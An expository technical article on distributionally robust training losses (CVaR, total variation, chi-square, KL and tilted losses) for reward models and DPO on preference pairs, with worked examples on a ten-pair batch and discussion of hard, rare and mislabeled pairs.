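# Distributionally robust losses over single preference pairs, without group labels

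## Reward models, preference pairs and the average loss

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To train the reward model, the developer must combine its errors on thousands of comparisons into one number that training can reduce, and the standard choice is the plain average. Distributionally robust losses instead use the highest average error on any dataset that resembles the collected one. They give more weight to comparisons that the reward model gets badly wrong, and they do not require records of what kind of person or topic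 each comparison came from.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers. The answer an annotator preferred is called chosen and the other rejected. Datasets of such pairs vary in size. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model of InstructGPT (the OpenAI system whose recipe many later ones followed) learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, while the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x.

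Nobody writes these scores down for the model to copy. The annotator only says which answer is better, so training has to infer scores that would explain the choices, and for that it needs an assumption about how scores and choices hang together. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Writing each strength as e^r, with r the score, turns this into

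P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(-m)) = σ(m), where m = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

The difference m is the margin, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 means the model gives the two answers equal chances of being preferred. The margin is positive when the model scores the annotator's choice higher and negative when it scores the other answer higher.

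The formula depends only on the margin. Adding 5 to the scores of both answers changes nothing, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

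The Bradley–Terry model also makes assumptions that are often false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions, two of which are important here: that a single score per answer determines every preference, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. If beginners want a long explanation and experts want one line, no single score for the long answer can be right for both.

### The pair loss and its gradient

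Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair that means making σ(m) large, or equivalently making −log σ(m) small, and since σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(-m)), the quantity to reduce is

pair loss = log(1 + e^(-m)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.693 at 0, and 2.127 at −2. Once the margin is well below zero, each further drop of 1 adds about 1 to the loss. The average loss, also called the empirical risk, is the mean of the pair losses over the dataset, with every pair weighted equally.

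Pairs with equal weight in the average do not have equal influence on training. Training moves the reward model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The derivative of log(1 + e^(-m)) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so each pair pushes the parameters in the direction that would raise its own margin, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). This factor is also the probability the model currently gives to the opposite of the recorded choice. It is 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.881 at a margin of −2, which is almost nineteen times as large. The plain average therefore already gives extra influence to hard pairs, meaning those with a high loss under the current model, for whatever reason.

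The factor can never exceed 1, though, so a pair with a margin of −10 gets only slightly more weight than one with a margin of −2. It depends only on the margin, so it is the same whether the model or the annotator is wrong about the pair.

### The same loss without a reward model

A separate reward model is not strictly necessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can supply the scores itself. In RLHF the developer adjusts the language model π to earn a high reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model π_ref, normally the same model before this stage of training. That problem has an exact solution. The best π gives each answer the probability

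π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the score of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. What remains is a margin made entirely of log-probabilities:

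m = β [ log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ].

For example, if β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 4, the model's margin m on that pair is 1. Averaging log(1 + e^(-m)) over pairs gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO. Its gradient contains the factor σ(−m), which Rafailov and colleagues label "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". When they left this factor out, they found that the language model could degenerate.

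So a change to how pair losses are combined applies equally to a reward model and to DPO. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) start from these two averages and make each one robust in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

### What a low average can hide

Suppose a reward model has a margin of 3 on 90% of its pairs and a margin of −1 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 1.313, or about 0.175. A model with a margin of 1.65 on every pair has almost the same average loss, but it always agrees with the annotator, while the first model disagrees on one pair in ten. If those pairs include every question from one kind of user, the first model is always wrong for those users.

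Further training on the average loss may not fix this. For example, a parameter update could raise the large group's margin from 3 to 4 and lower the small group's from −1 to −1.3. The average loss would drop from 0.175 to 0.170, even though the model would do worse on the only pairs it had ranked incorrectly. Each pair in the small group gets more weight in the gradient because of the factor σ(−m), but the small group has only a ninth as many pairs.

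Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the combination of a low overall loss and a high loss for a small group "representation disparity". Their main worry was that users whom a system serves badly would leave, the next round of data would contain fewer of them, and the retrained system would serve the remaining ones even worse.

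Measured results show much the same pattern as the arithmetic. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Its accuracy on new photographs was 94.8% on average but only 41.1% on the worst group. The training losses did not reveal this neglected group, because the network had fitted its training photographs almost perfectly, rare groups included. Reward models have this problem less often because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, developers usually train them for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

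Evidence about reward models themselves comes from a study of dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rule-based software to translate 1,843 test pairs from RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested agreed with the recorded preferences less often on the translated pairs, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was translated. The 4 points are a rough figure because the translations are imperfect and the test assumes that the original preferences still hold after translation. Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop is partly explained by the scarcity of the dialect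 in reward models' training data.

### Why the groups are usually missing

When the groups are recorded, a direct remedy is to compute each group's average loss separately and train the model to reduce the largest. Sagawa and colleagues applied this method to classifiers, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to DPO. The method requires a group label on every training pair.

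Preference datasets rarely have group labels, partly because of how people build them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public datasets either used one annotator per pair or merged several judgements into one, and that since 2022 the developers of major models have all but stopped reporting who their annotators are. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that, after merging, a pair that split five annotators three to two looks the same as a pair on which all five agreed. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, at first gave only the mean score of five annotators, though a later update added the individual ratings.

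Privacy is another reason. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which was collected from 3,603 annotators in five countries with the aim that nobody could trace the data back to an individual. Hashimoto and colleagues note that online services often do not ask users for sensitive details.

Their other point, that it may be unclear beforehand which groups deserve protection, is harder to address with better record-keeping. RewardBench has no field for dialect, so Mire and colleagues had to estimate it with a classifier, after they had already decided that dialect was worth checking. For robust losses, a kind of prompt or annotator that has no label in the data still counts as a subpopulation, even though the developer does not know how large it is or that it exists.

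### A batch of ten pairs

Without group labels, the losses are the only signal available for training. An invented batch of ten preference pairs, ordered by how well the current reward model fits them, shows how much information the losses provide.

| Pair | Margin m | Pair loss | Gradient factor σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
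| 4 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 9 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 10 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| Mean | 1.05 | 0.512 | 0.307 |

The average loss of 0.512 does not describe any of the pairs particularly well. Pairs nine and ten make up two thirds of the total loss and, even when all pairs have equal weight, a little over half of the total gradient factor.

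Pair nine is labeled correctly. Its prompt is of a rare kind, such as a question in a dialect that few other pairs contain, and the reward model has not yet learned what makes an answer to it good. The pair's loss is high because the model is wrong, and giving the pair more weight would help correct the mistake.

Pair ten's label is reversed, perhaps because the annotator misread the instructions or clicked on the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues list such causes, and cite a finding that plain error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements between annotators in two well-known datasets. The reward model is right about this pair. With the label corrected, the margin would be +2 and the loss 0.127, and the average loss for the batch would fall to 0.312 without any change to the model. With the label reversed, every training step on pair ten pushes the model away from a correct judgement,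 and pushes harder than pair nine does in the useful direction.

The training procedure receives only the ten losses, with no information about where the pairs came from. Judged by loss alone, pair ten is a harder example of the same kind as pair nine, so a rule that gives more weight to high losses will increase the weight of both, usually pair ten's the most. Such a rule is worth using only if the extra weight on pairs like nine helps more than the extra weight on pairs like ten harms.

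## Averages over the hardest pairs (CVaR and total variation)

A robust loss limits how far the weights may move away from equal, and within that limit it uses the weights that make the current model's loss as high as possible. Write ℓ_i(θ) for the loss of pair i under a reward model with parameters θ, and q_i for the weight of that pair, with all weights non-negative and adding up to 1. Training then solves

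min over θ of [ max over q in B of Σ q_i ℓ_i(θ) ].

The ambiguity set, or ball, B contains every weighting of the n training pairs that is close enough to the original weighting of 1/n each. People often picture the inner maximum as an adversary who looks at the current losses and picks the weighting in B that makes the weighted loss largest. The developer then adjusts θ to reduce that loss. Mandal and colleagues state their reward-model loss in this form, with B as the set of distributions within a distance ρ of the preference dataset.

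Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with the first distributionally robust problem. In 1958 he worked out how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Balls around a dataset came later, and their advantage is that the radius can shrink. At radius zero only equal weights remain, and the problem reduces to the average loss. With no limit on the radius, the adversary puts all the weight on the hardest pair, and training minimizes the maximum loss. On the ten-pair batch, the average loss is 0.512 and the maximum is 2.127. The shape of the ball determines which pairs gain weight as the radius grows.

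### The gradient of a worst case

To train the model, the developer needs the gradient of the inner maximum; call it L(θ). This looks awkward, because a change in θ changes the losses, and with new losses the adversary might choose new weights. Danskin's theorem, which J. M. Danskin published in 1967, removes the difficulty. If a single weighting q* attains the maximum at the current parameters, then

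gradient of L(θ) = Σ q*_i × (gradient of ℓ_i(θ)).

So a training step finds the worst-case weights, treats them as constants, and adds up the pair gradients with those weights.

Let F(θ) = Σ q*_i ℓ_i(θ), with q* held fixed. F equals L at the current parameters. Everywhere else L is at least as large as F, because the adversary can still choose q* and may have a better option. The difference L − F therefore has a minimum at the current parameters, so its gradient is zero there, and L and F have the same gradient. As θ moves away, the adversary's change of weights can raise L above F, but by an amount that shrinks faster than the step does. The argument doesn't require the losses to be convex in θ, which matters because for a neural network they aren't.

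Under a robust loss, each pair therefore pushes the reward model with strength q*_i σ(−m_i), its robust weight times its usual gradient factor.

Pairs three and four of the batch have equal losses. If the ball allows full weight on only one of them, several weightings reach the same maximum, so L has a kink and no single gradient. Training code can use any of these weightings, and exact ties are rare among real pairs.

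### CVaR as a tail mean, a cap and a threshold

CVaR (conditional value-at-risk) comes from finance, where it measures the average of the worst losses on an investment. For preference pairs, CVaR at level α is the mean loss of the hardest fraction α of the pairs. At α = 0.2, the hardest pairs in the batch of ten are the two with losses 1.313 and 2.127, so the CVaR is 1.72.

CVaR is also a worst case over a ball of weightings. In Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, it is the maximum of Σ q_i ℓ_i over all weightings that give no pair more than 1/(αn), which is 1/α times its equal share. This equals the tail mean because moving weight from an easier pair to a harder one that is below the cap raises the sum. The worst-case weighting therefore fills the hardest pair to its cap, then the next hardest, and so on. Each full pair takes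 1/(αn), so the total weight of 1 runs out after αn pairs. With ten pairs and α = 0.2, the cap is 0.5, and the two hardest pairs, nine and ten, get 0.5 each.

If αn isn't a whole number, the last pair included gets the remaining weight. At α = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, so pairs nine and ten get 0.4 each and pair eight gets the remaining 0.2, for a value of 1.471.

The same level can mean different things in different papers, because some use it for the fraction left out of the average. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the cap is 1/(1 − α) times the original probability, so a level of 0.8 there corresponds to α = 0.2 here.

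Rockafellar and Uryasev found another way to write CVaR, which removes the adversary altogether:

CVaR at level α = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × mean of (ℓ_i − η)+ ].

Here (x)+ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η is a threshold on the loss. For any threshold and any permitted weights,

Σ q_i ℓ_i = η + Σ q_i (ℓ_i − η) ≤ η + (1/(αn)) Σ (ℓ_i − η)+,

because dropping the negative terms and raising every weight to the cap can only increase the sum. The right-hand side is therefore never below the capped maximum. The two are equal when η lies on the border between the pairs inside the tail and those outside it. Inside the tail the weights are already at the cap, and outside it both sides are zero.

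On the batch with α = 0.2, the expression is 2.562 at η = 0 and 1.820 at η = 0.3. It falls to 1.720 at η = 0.474, the loss of pair eight, stays there until η = 1.313, the loss of pair nine, and rises to 2.064 at η = 2. Raising η by a small amount adds that amount to the expression and subtracts half of it for every pair whose loss is still above η. The expression therefore falls when three pairs are above η, stays the same when two are, and rises when only one is. Kuhn and colleagues note that the minimizing η is the value-at-risk, the finance term for the loss at the border of the tail.

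With this version, a developer can minimize an ordinary average over pairs, optimizing θ and η together. Pairs with a loss below η contribute nothing to the model's gradient, so CVaR amounts to a cut-off on the margin, which connects it to margin losses.

### The average top-k loss

CVaR is also known in machine learning as the average top-k loss. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) proposed training classifiers on the mean of the k largest losses, which is exactly CVaR at level α when k = αn. Setting k = n gives the average loss, and k = 1 gives the maximum loss. The paper uses the threshold version to train on one example at a time. If the sampled example's loss is above the threshold, the model takes a gradient step and the threshold rises by (1 − α) times the step size. Otherwise the model skips the example's loss, and the threshold falls by α times the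 step size. The threshold settles where a fraction α of the examples have losses above it.

The top-k loss is the k-th largest loss alone. For k = 2, the batch has a top-k loss of 1.313 and an average top-k loss of 1.720. The top-k loss would put all its weight on pair nine and ignore pair ten, which happens to be right for this batch. Fan and colleagues say it is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum loss, but it is not convex in the individual losses, which makes it harder to minimize. The average of the top k is convex and never smaller than the k-th largest loss, so researchers widely use it as a replacement, according to the survey *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022).

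Fan and colleagues illustrated the trade-off by fitting linear classifiers to synthetic two-dimensional datasets of 200 points with small clusters and a few outliers. The classifier fitted with the average loss did poorly on the small clusters, and the outliers distorted the one fitted with the maximum loss. The average top-k loss with k = 10 did better on the small clusters and gave a classifier closer to the best possible one. The datasets were built to have both problems, so the result shows that an intermediate k can help but is little evidence of how often it does.

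Fan and colleagues also proved a limit on how small k can be. With unlimited data and a completely flexible model, minimizing the loss is guaranteed to produce a model that picks the likelier label for every input if α exceeds the lowest average loss any model could reach, with the loss rescaled to equal 1 at a margin of 0. The resulting model can fail to pick the likelier label if α is below the share of labels that even the best possible model gets wrong.

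Their theorem concerns two-class problems, and a preference pair is a two-class problem in which the two answers are the classes. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of labels at random, regardless of the prompt. The lowest average loss is then 0.469 after rescaling. The theorem therefore guarantees success for α above 0.469 and rules it out for α below 0.1, but does not settle the values in between.

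Suppose 10% of the labels are reversed and the reward model gives the truly better answer a margin of m on every pair. The correctly labeled pairs then have loss log(1 + e^(-m)), and the reversed ones have loss log(1 + e^m). At α = 0.2 and positive m, the hardest fifth contains all the reversed pairs and an equal number of correctly labeled ones. The mean of their losses is lowest at m = 0, so a model trained on this CVaR would learn to score the two answers the same. At α = 0.3, correct labels outnumber reversed ones in the tail by two to one, and the best margin is log 2, or 0.69. Minimizing the average loss over all pairs would give a margin of log 9, or 2.20. Real errors don't fall this evenly, but the example gives a rough rule that α should be well above twice the share of reversed labels.

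### Total variation

The total variation distance between a weighting q and equal weights is

½ Σ |q_i − 1/n|.

The factor of one half corrects for counting moved weight twice, once at the pair it leaves and once at the pair it reaches. The distance is therefore the total weight moved, and within a ball of radius ρ the adversary can move at most ρ.

Moving a small weight w from a pair with loss a to a pair with loss b changes the total by w(b − a). The best move takes weight from the easiest pair and gives it to the hardest one, and this remains true until the adversary has used up ρ. There is no cap on what the hardest pair may receive, so the adversary has no reason to give any weight to the second hardest. After the move, the hardest fraction 1 − ρ of the data still has its original weight and contributes (1 − ρ) times its mean loss. The weight that moved contributes ρ times the largest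 loss. Together,

worst case over total variation = (1 − ρ) × CVaR at level (1 − ρ) + ρ × maximum loss.

On the batch with ρ = 0.2, pairs one and two each lose their full weight of 0.1. Pair ten receives that weight and ends with 0.3, while pairs three to nine keep 0.1 each. CVaR at level 0.8 is 0.625, so the worst case is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.925.

Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula for general distributions, and *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) applies it to the control of systems with random disturbances. In the general version, the adversary can move weight to any possible outcome, including ones absent from the data. This would not work for preference pairs, because the pair loss has no upper limit, so the adversary could always choose a pair with a still lower margin. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a restricted version,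 in which only outcomes that have some probability in the data may gain weight. The maximum in the formula is then the largest loss in the data, as in the calculation on the batch.

Even then, the maximum is fragile. Under total variation with ρ = 0.2, the hardest pair in a dataset of 100,000 counts as much as 20,001 ordinary pairs. Under CVaR at α = 0.2 it counts as much as five, however large the dataset is. Mandal and colleagues, who mainly use total variation, compute the weights separately in each minibatch, which limits the concentration. In a minibatch of 64 with the same ρ, the hardest pair would count as much as about 14 ordinary ones.

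### What happens to the second-hardest pair

CVaR and total variation both upweight hard examples, but they have very different effects on pair nine, the correctly labeled pair of a rare kind. The table gives each pair's weight and the share of the total push on the margins (weight times gradient factor) that comes from pairs nine and ten.

| | Average loss | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 |
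|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1 and 2 (each) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs 3 to 8 (each) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pair 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pair 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value of the loss | 0.512 | 1.720 | 0.925 |
| Push from pair 9 | 24% | 45% | 16% |
| Push from pair 10 | 29% | 55% | 56% |

CVaR raises the weights of pairs nine and ten by the same factor, so their influence relative to each other is the same as under the average loss. Total variation triples the weight of pair ten, whose label is reversed, and leaves pair nine's weight unchanged, so pair nine's share of the total influence falls from 24% to 16%. A developer who chose total variation to help pairs like nine would have reduced their share in this batch.

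The two settings of 0.2 measure different things, so part of the contrast could come from the size of the balls. CVaR at α = 0.2 moves 0.8 of the weight, four times as much as total variation at ρ = 0.2. But the difference is larger when the amounts match. Total variation at ρ = 0.8 gives pair ten a weight of 0.9 and leaves pair nine at 0.1, for a value of 2.046. CVaR at α = 0.8 moves 0.2 of the weight, the same amount as total variation at ρ = 0.2, and spreads it over eight pairs, each of which ends with 0.125. Total variation does not raise pair nine above 0.1 at any radius while pair ten has the larger loss.

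If pair nine had the highest loss, total variation would give it all the extra weight, and pair ten would get none. Training can also lower a correctly labeled pair's loss until another pair has the highest loss, and the extra weight then jumps to that pair. Chi-square balls, such as the one Hashimoto and colleagues used, and KL balls avoid these jumps because their weights rise gradually with the loss.

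CVaR gives eight of the ten pairs in the table no weight, so nothing in that training step keeps the model from getting worse on them. They regain weight only after their losses have risen enough to put them in the hardest fifth. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes a ball that combines the cap with a floor. Every pair keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its original weight, and the adversary distributes the remaining ε under the CVaR cap. The worst case is then (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times CVaR. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, pairs nine and ten get 0.3 each, the other eight keep 0.05 each, and the batch loss is 1.116. Pair ten has the same weight here as under total variation with ρ = 0.2, but pair nine has three times as much.

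## Weights that grow with the loss (chi-square and KL)

Under chi-square and KL balls, a pair's weight rises gradually with its loss. The steepness depends on one function that the developer chooses.

### One function for each ball

Let t_i = n q_i be the ratio of pair i's weight to its equal share. A ratio of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and a ratio of 3 triples it. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence between a weighting and equal weights is the mean of f(t_i) over the n pairs, and the ball of radius ρ contains every weighting for which this mean is at most ρ. Four choices of f give the four balls:

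- total variation: f(t) = ½|t − 1|
- chi-square: f(t) = ½(t − 1)²
- KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence): f(t) = t log t − t + 1
- CVaR at level α: f(t) = 0 up to t = 1/α, and infinite beyond it

Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because the ratios always average 1. So some papers write the KL function as t log t alone.

To find the worst-case weights, choose any λ > 0 and any η. For every weighting in the ball,

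Σ q_i ℓ_i ≤ η + λρ + mean of [ t_i(ℓ_i − η) − λ f(t_i) ].

The two sides differ by λ times the unused part of the radius, which can't be negative inside the ball. The terms with η cancel because the ratios average 1. Each bracket now contains only one pair's ratio, so one can maximize the brackets separately. For a smooth f, a bracket is highest where

f′(t_i) = (ℓ_i − η)/λ,

or at t_i = 0 if no positive ratio satisfies this. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a theorem of Shapiro's that makes the bound exact: with the best λ and η, the right-hand side equals the worst case.

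So the slope of f determines the weights. If the slope rises quickly with t, a high loss adds only modest weight. For total variation, the slope stays at ½ for every t above 1, so all the weight that moves can go to the hardest pair. CVaR's function is flat up to the cap, so every pair above the threshold gets the capped weight.

### Chi-square weights and the variance

For chi-square the slope is t − 1, which makes the worst-case ratio a straight line in the loss. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, obtain the line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Let ℓ̄ be the average loss and Var the variance of the pair losses. Since the ratios average 1,

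Σ q_i ℓ_i = ℓ̄ + mean of (t_i − 1)(ℓ_i − ℓ̄) ≤ ℓ̄ + √(2ρ Var).

The two sides are equal when t_i − 1 is proportional to ℓ_i − ℓ̄ and the weighting uses the whole radius, which gives

t_i = 1 + √(2ρ) × (ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the losses. A pair's ratio depends only on how many standard deviations its loss lies above or below the average.

In the ten-pair batch, the average loss is 0.512 and the standard deviation is 0.642. At ρ = 0.1, pair ten's loss is 2.5 standard deviations above the average and its weight is 0.212. Pair nine's loss is 1.25 above and its weight is 0.156, while pair one's weight falls to 0.068. The worst-case loss is 0.800. Pair nine's share of the total push on the margins rises from 24% under the average loss to 27%, and pair ten's rises from 29% to 44%. Unlike the total variation ball, the chi-square ball helps pair nine, but it gives more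 help to pair ten, whose label is reversed.

For small radii, chi-square robustness is a penalty on the spread of the losses, as the formula suggests. The two differ once the formula would give some pair a negative weight. At ρ = 2, it would give pair one a weight of −0.044, so a training step would try to raise the loss of a pair that the model already gets right, to bring it closer to the others. The ball excludes negative weights, so this cannot happen. The worst case over the ball also stays convex in the parameters when every pair loss is convex, because it is a maximum of convex functions, whereas a direct penalty on the standard deviation is generally not convex.

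Duchi and Namkoong's 2016 ball has radius ρ/n, which shrinks as data accumulate, because it is meant to guard against a finite sample misstating the true average, not to protect small groups. For shifts in the population, they keep the radius fixed in their 2018 paper. In *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) set the radius to a chi-square quantile divided by n to get confidence intervals. With that radius, at 95% confidence and 100,000 pairs, a pair whose loss is one standard deviation above the average would gain only 0.6% in weight, which would do almost nothing for pairs like nine.

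Papers also differ on whether the chi-square function includes a factor of ½. Mandal and colleagues include it, as does *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026), but Hashimoto and colleagues don't. Duchi and Namkoong included it in one 2016 paper and left it out of another, written with Glynn, so the variance term is √(2ρ Var/n) in the first and √(ρ Var/n) in the second. A radius of r without the ½ gives the same ball as ρ = r/2 with it. Anyone copying a radius from a paper should check which definition it uses, because mixing them up doubles or halves the radius.

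### Larger radii bring back a threshold

On the ten-pair batch, pair one's weight reaches zero at ρ = 0.96. Beyond that the line has to stop at zero, and the worst case becomes

min over η of [ √(1 + 2ρ) × √(mean of ((ℓ_i − η)+)²) + η ],

with weights proportional to (ℓ_i − η)+. This has the same form as the threshold version of CVaR, except that it squares the excess over the threshold. Hashimoto and colleagues describe examples with losses below the threshold as completely ignored. That is true only once the threshold has risen above the lowest loss. At ρ = 0.1 the best threshold for the batch is −0.92, and since no pair loss is negative, every pair counts.

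At ρ = 2 the threshold is 0.350. Pairs one to seven get zero weight, and pairs eight, nine and ten get weights of 0.043, 0.336 and 0.621, for a worst-case loss of 1.782. The variance formula gives 1.797, which is slightly too high because it allows negative weights. This ball is just large enough to contain the CVaR weighting at α = 0.2, which put 0.5 on each of pairs nine and ten and gave a loss of 1.720. The worst-case weighting in the chi-square ball has a higher loss because it puts more weight on pair ten and less on pair nine.

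Hashimoto and colleagues define the ball without the ½, but their formula uses the factor √(1 + 2r), which belongs to the ball with the ½. The correct factor for their ball is √(1 + r). Their formula therefore gives the worst case over a ball of twice the radius, which is a valid but looser upper bound on the worst case over their own ball.

### The Cressie–Read family

Chi-square and KL both belong to a family of divergences that Cressie and Read introduced in 1984, with a parameter k:

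f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)).

Setting k = 2 gives chi-square, and letting k approach 1 gives KL. The slope of f_k is (t^(k−1) − 1)/(k − 1), and solving for t as before gives weights proportional to (ℓ_i − η)+ raised to the power 1/(k − 1). Above the threshold η, the weight grows linearly with ℓ_i − η at k = 2, as its square at k = 1.5 and as its cube root at k = 4. As k approaches 1, the power grows without limit and the curve becomes exponential. As k grows, the power falls towards zero and the weights above the threshold become equal, as under CVaR.

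Suppose the threshold is 0.313, the loss of pairs six and seven. Pair nine's loss is then 1.000 above the threshold and pair ten's is 1.814 above it. Pair ten would get 1.2 times the weight of pair nine at k = 4, 1.8 times at k = 2 and 3.3 times at k = 1.5. A smaller k therefore puts more of the weight on the highest losses.

That trust also requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong show that the gap between the trained model's robust loss and the best achievable one shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) for k of 2 or more, but only as n^(−1/3) at k = 1.5. Halving the gap takes about four times as much data in the first case and eight times in the second. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better, because the worst case depends on rare, large losses that a small sample may not contain.

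Duchi and Namkoong tested the effect of k by fitting linear classifiers to 100 simulated points, with a random 10% of the labels reversed, and then rotating the true decision boundary. Without rotation, the classifier trained on the average loss did best on new data. After a large rotation the order reversed, and k = 1.5, the most robust setting, did best. The test is artificial, since a half turn reverses what every point's label should be, and any classifier that made less confident predictions from the old boundary would have a lower loss. They don't claim to know the right k, and they call a general theory for choosing f and ρ an open question. They suggest tuning both on held-out data split into deliberately unlike parts, for example by loss. For a reward model, a small set of preference pairs from a group where the model is known to do badly would serve the same purpose, if one exists.

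### KL balls and the tilted loss

For KL the slope of f is log t, so the worst-case ratio is e^((ℓ_i − η)/λ). Writing τ for λ and choosing η so that the weights add up to 1 gives

q_i = e^(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ e^(ℓ_j/τ).

This is exponential tilting, and τ is its temperature. As τ grows, the weights approach equality, and as τ falls towards zero the hardest pair takes everything. Putting the weights back into the bound gives the worst case over a KL ball:

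min over τ > 0 of [ τρ + τ log(mean of e^(ℓ_i/τ)) ].

The second term is the tilted loss. It is the maximum over all weights, without a ball, of the weighted loss minus τ times the KL divergence from equal weights. A developer can therefore fix the radius and solve for τ, or fix τ and minimize the tilted loss alone. The radius that corresponds to a given τ is the KL divergence of the tilted weights from equal weights.

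At τ = 1, pair ten in the batch gets weight 0.380 and pair nine gets 0.168. The weighted loss is 1.133, and the KL divergence from equal weights is 0.341. The tilted loss is the difference, 0.792, so it does not measure the same thing as the chi-square value of 0.800, although the two are close. On this batch, τ = 1 corresponds to a KL ball with ρ = 0.341. A KL ball with ρ = 0.1, the radius used for chi-square above, has a temperature of 1.72. It gives pair ten 0.235 and pair nine 0.146, and its worst-case loss is 0.830.

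The chi-square and KL balls give nearly the same worst-case loss when ρ is small. Duchi and colleagues show that all smooth f-divergences with the same curvature at t = 1 have the same first-order expansion, the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The KL function and the chi-square function with the ½ both have a curvature of 1, which is a good reason to keep the ½. At ρ = 0.1, the two worst-case losses no longer closely agree on the batch because its losses are so skewed.

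In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), Li, Beirami and colleagues proposed minimizing the tilted loss as a general replacement for the average. They use t = 1/τ and also allow negative t, which gives hard examples less weight and suits data with wrong labels. For positive t, they prove that as t rises, the highest loss of the resulting model never increases and its average loss never decreases. The proof covers models like logistic regression but not neural networks. They tuned t over values from 0.1 to 200 (τ from 10 down to 0.005), so their work supplies no default for reward models. In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), Li, Beirami and colleagues add that the curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to t, so training needs smaller steps at low temperatures.

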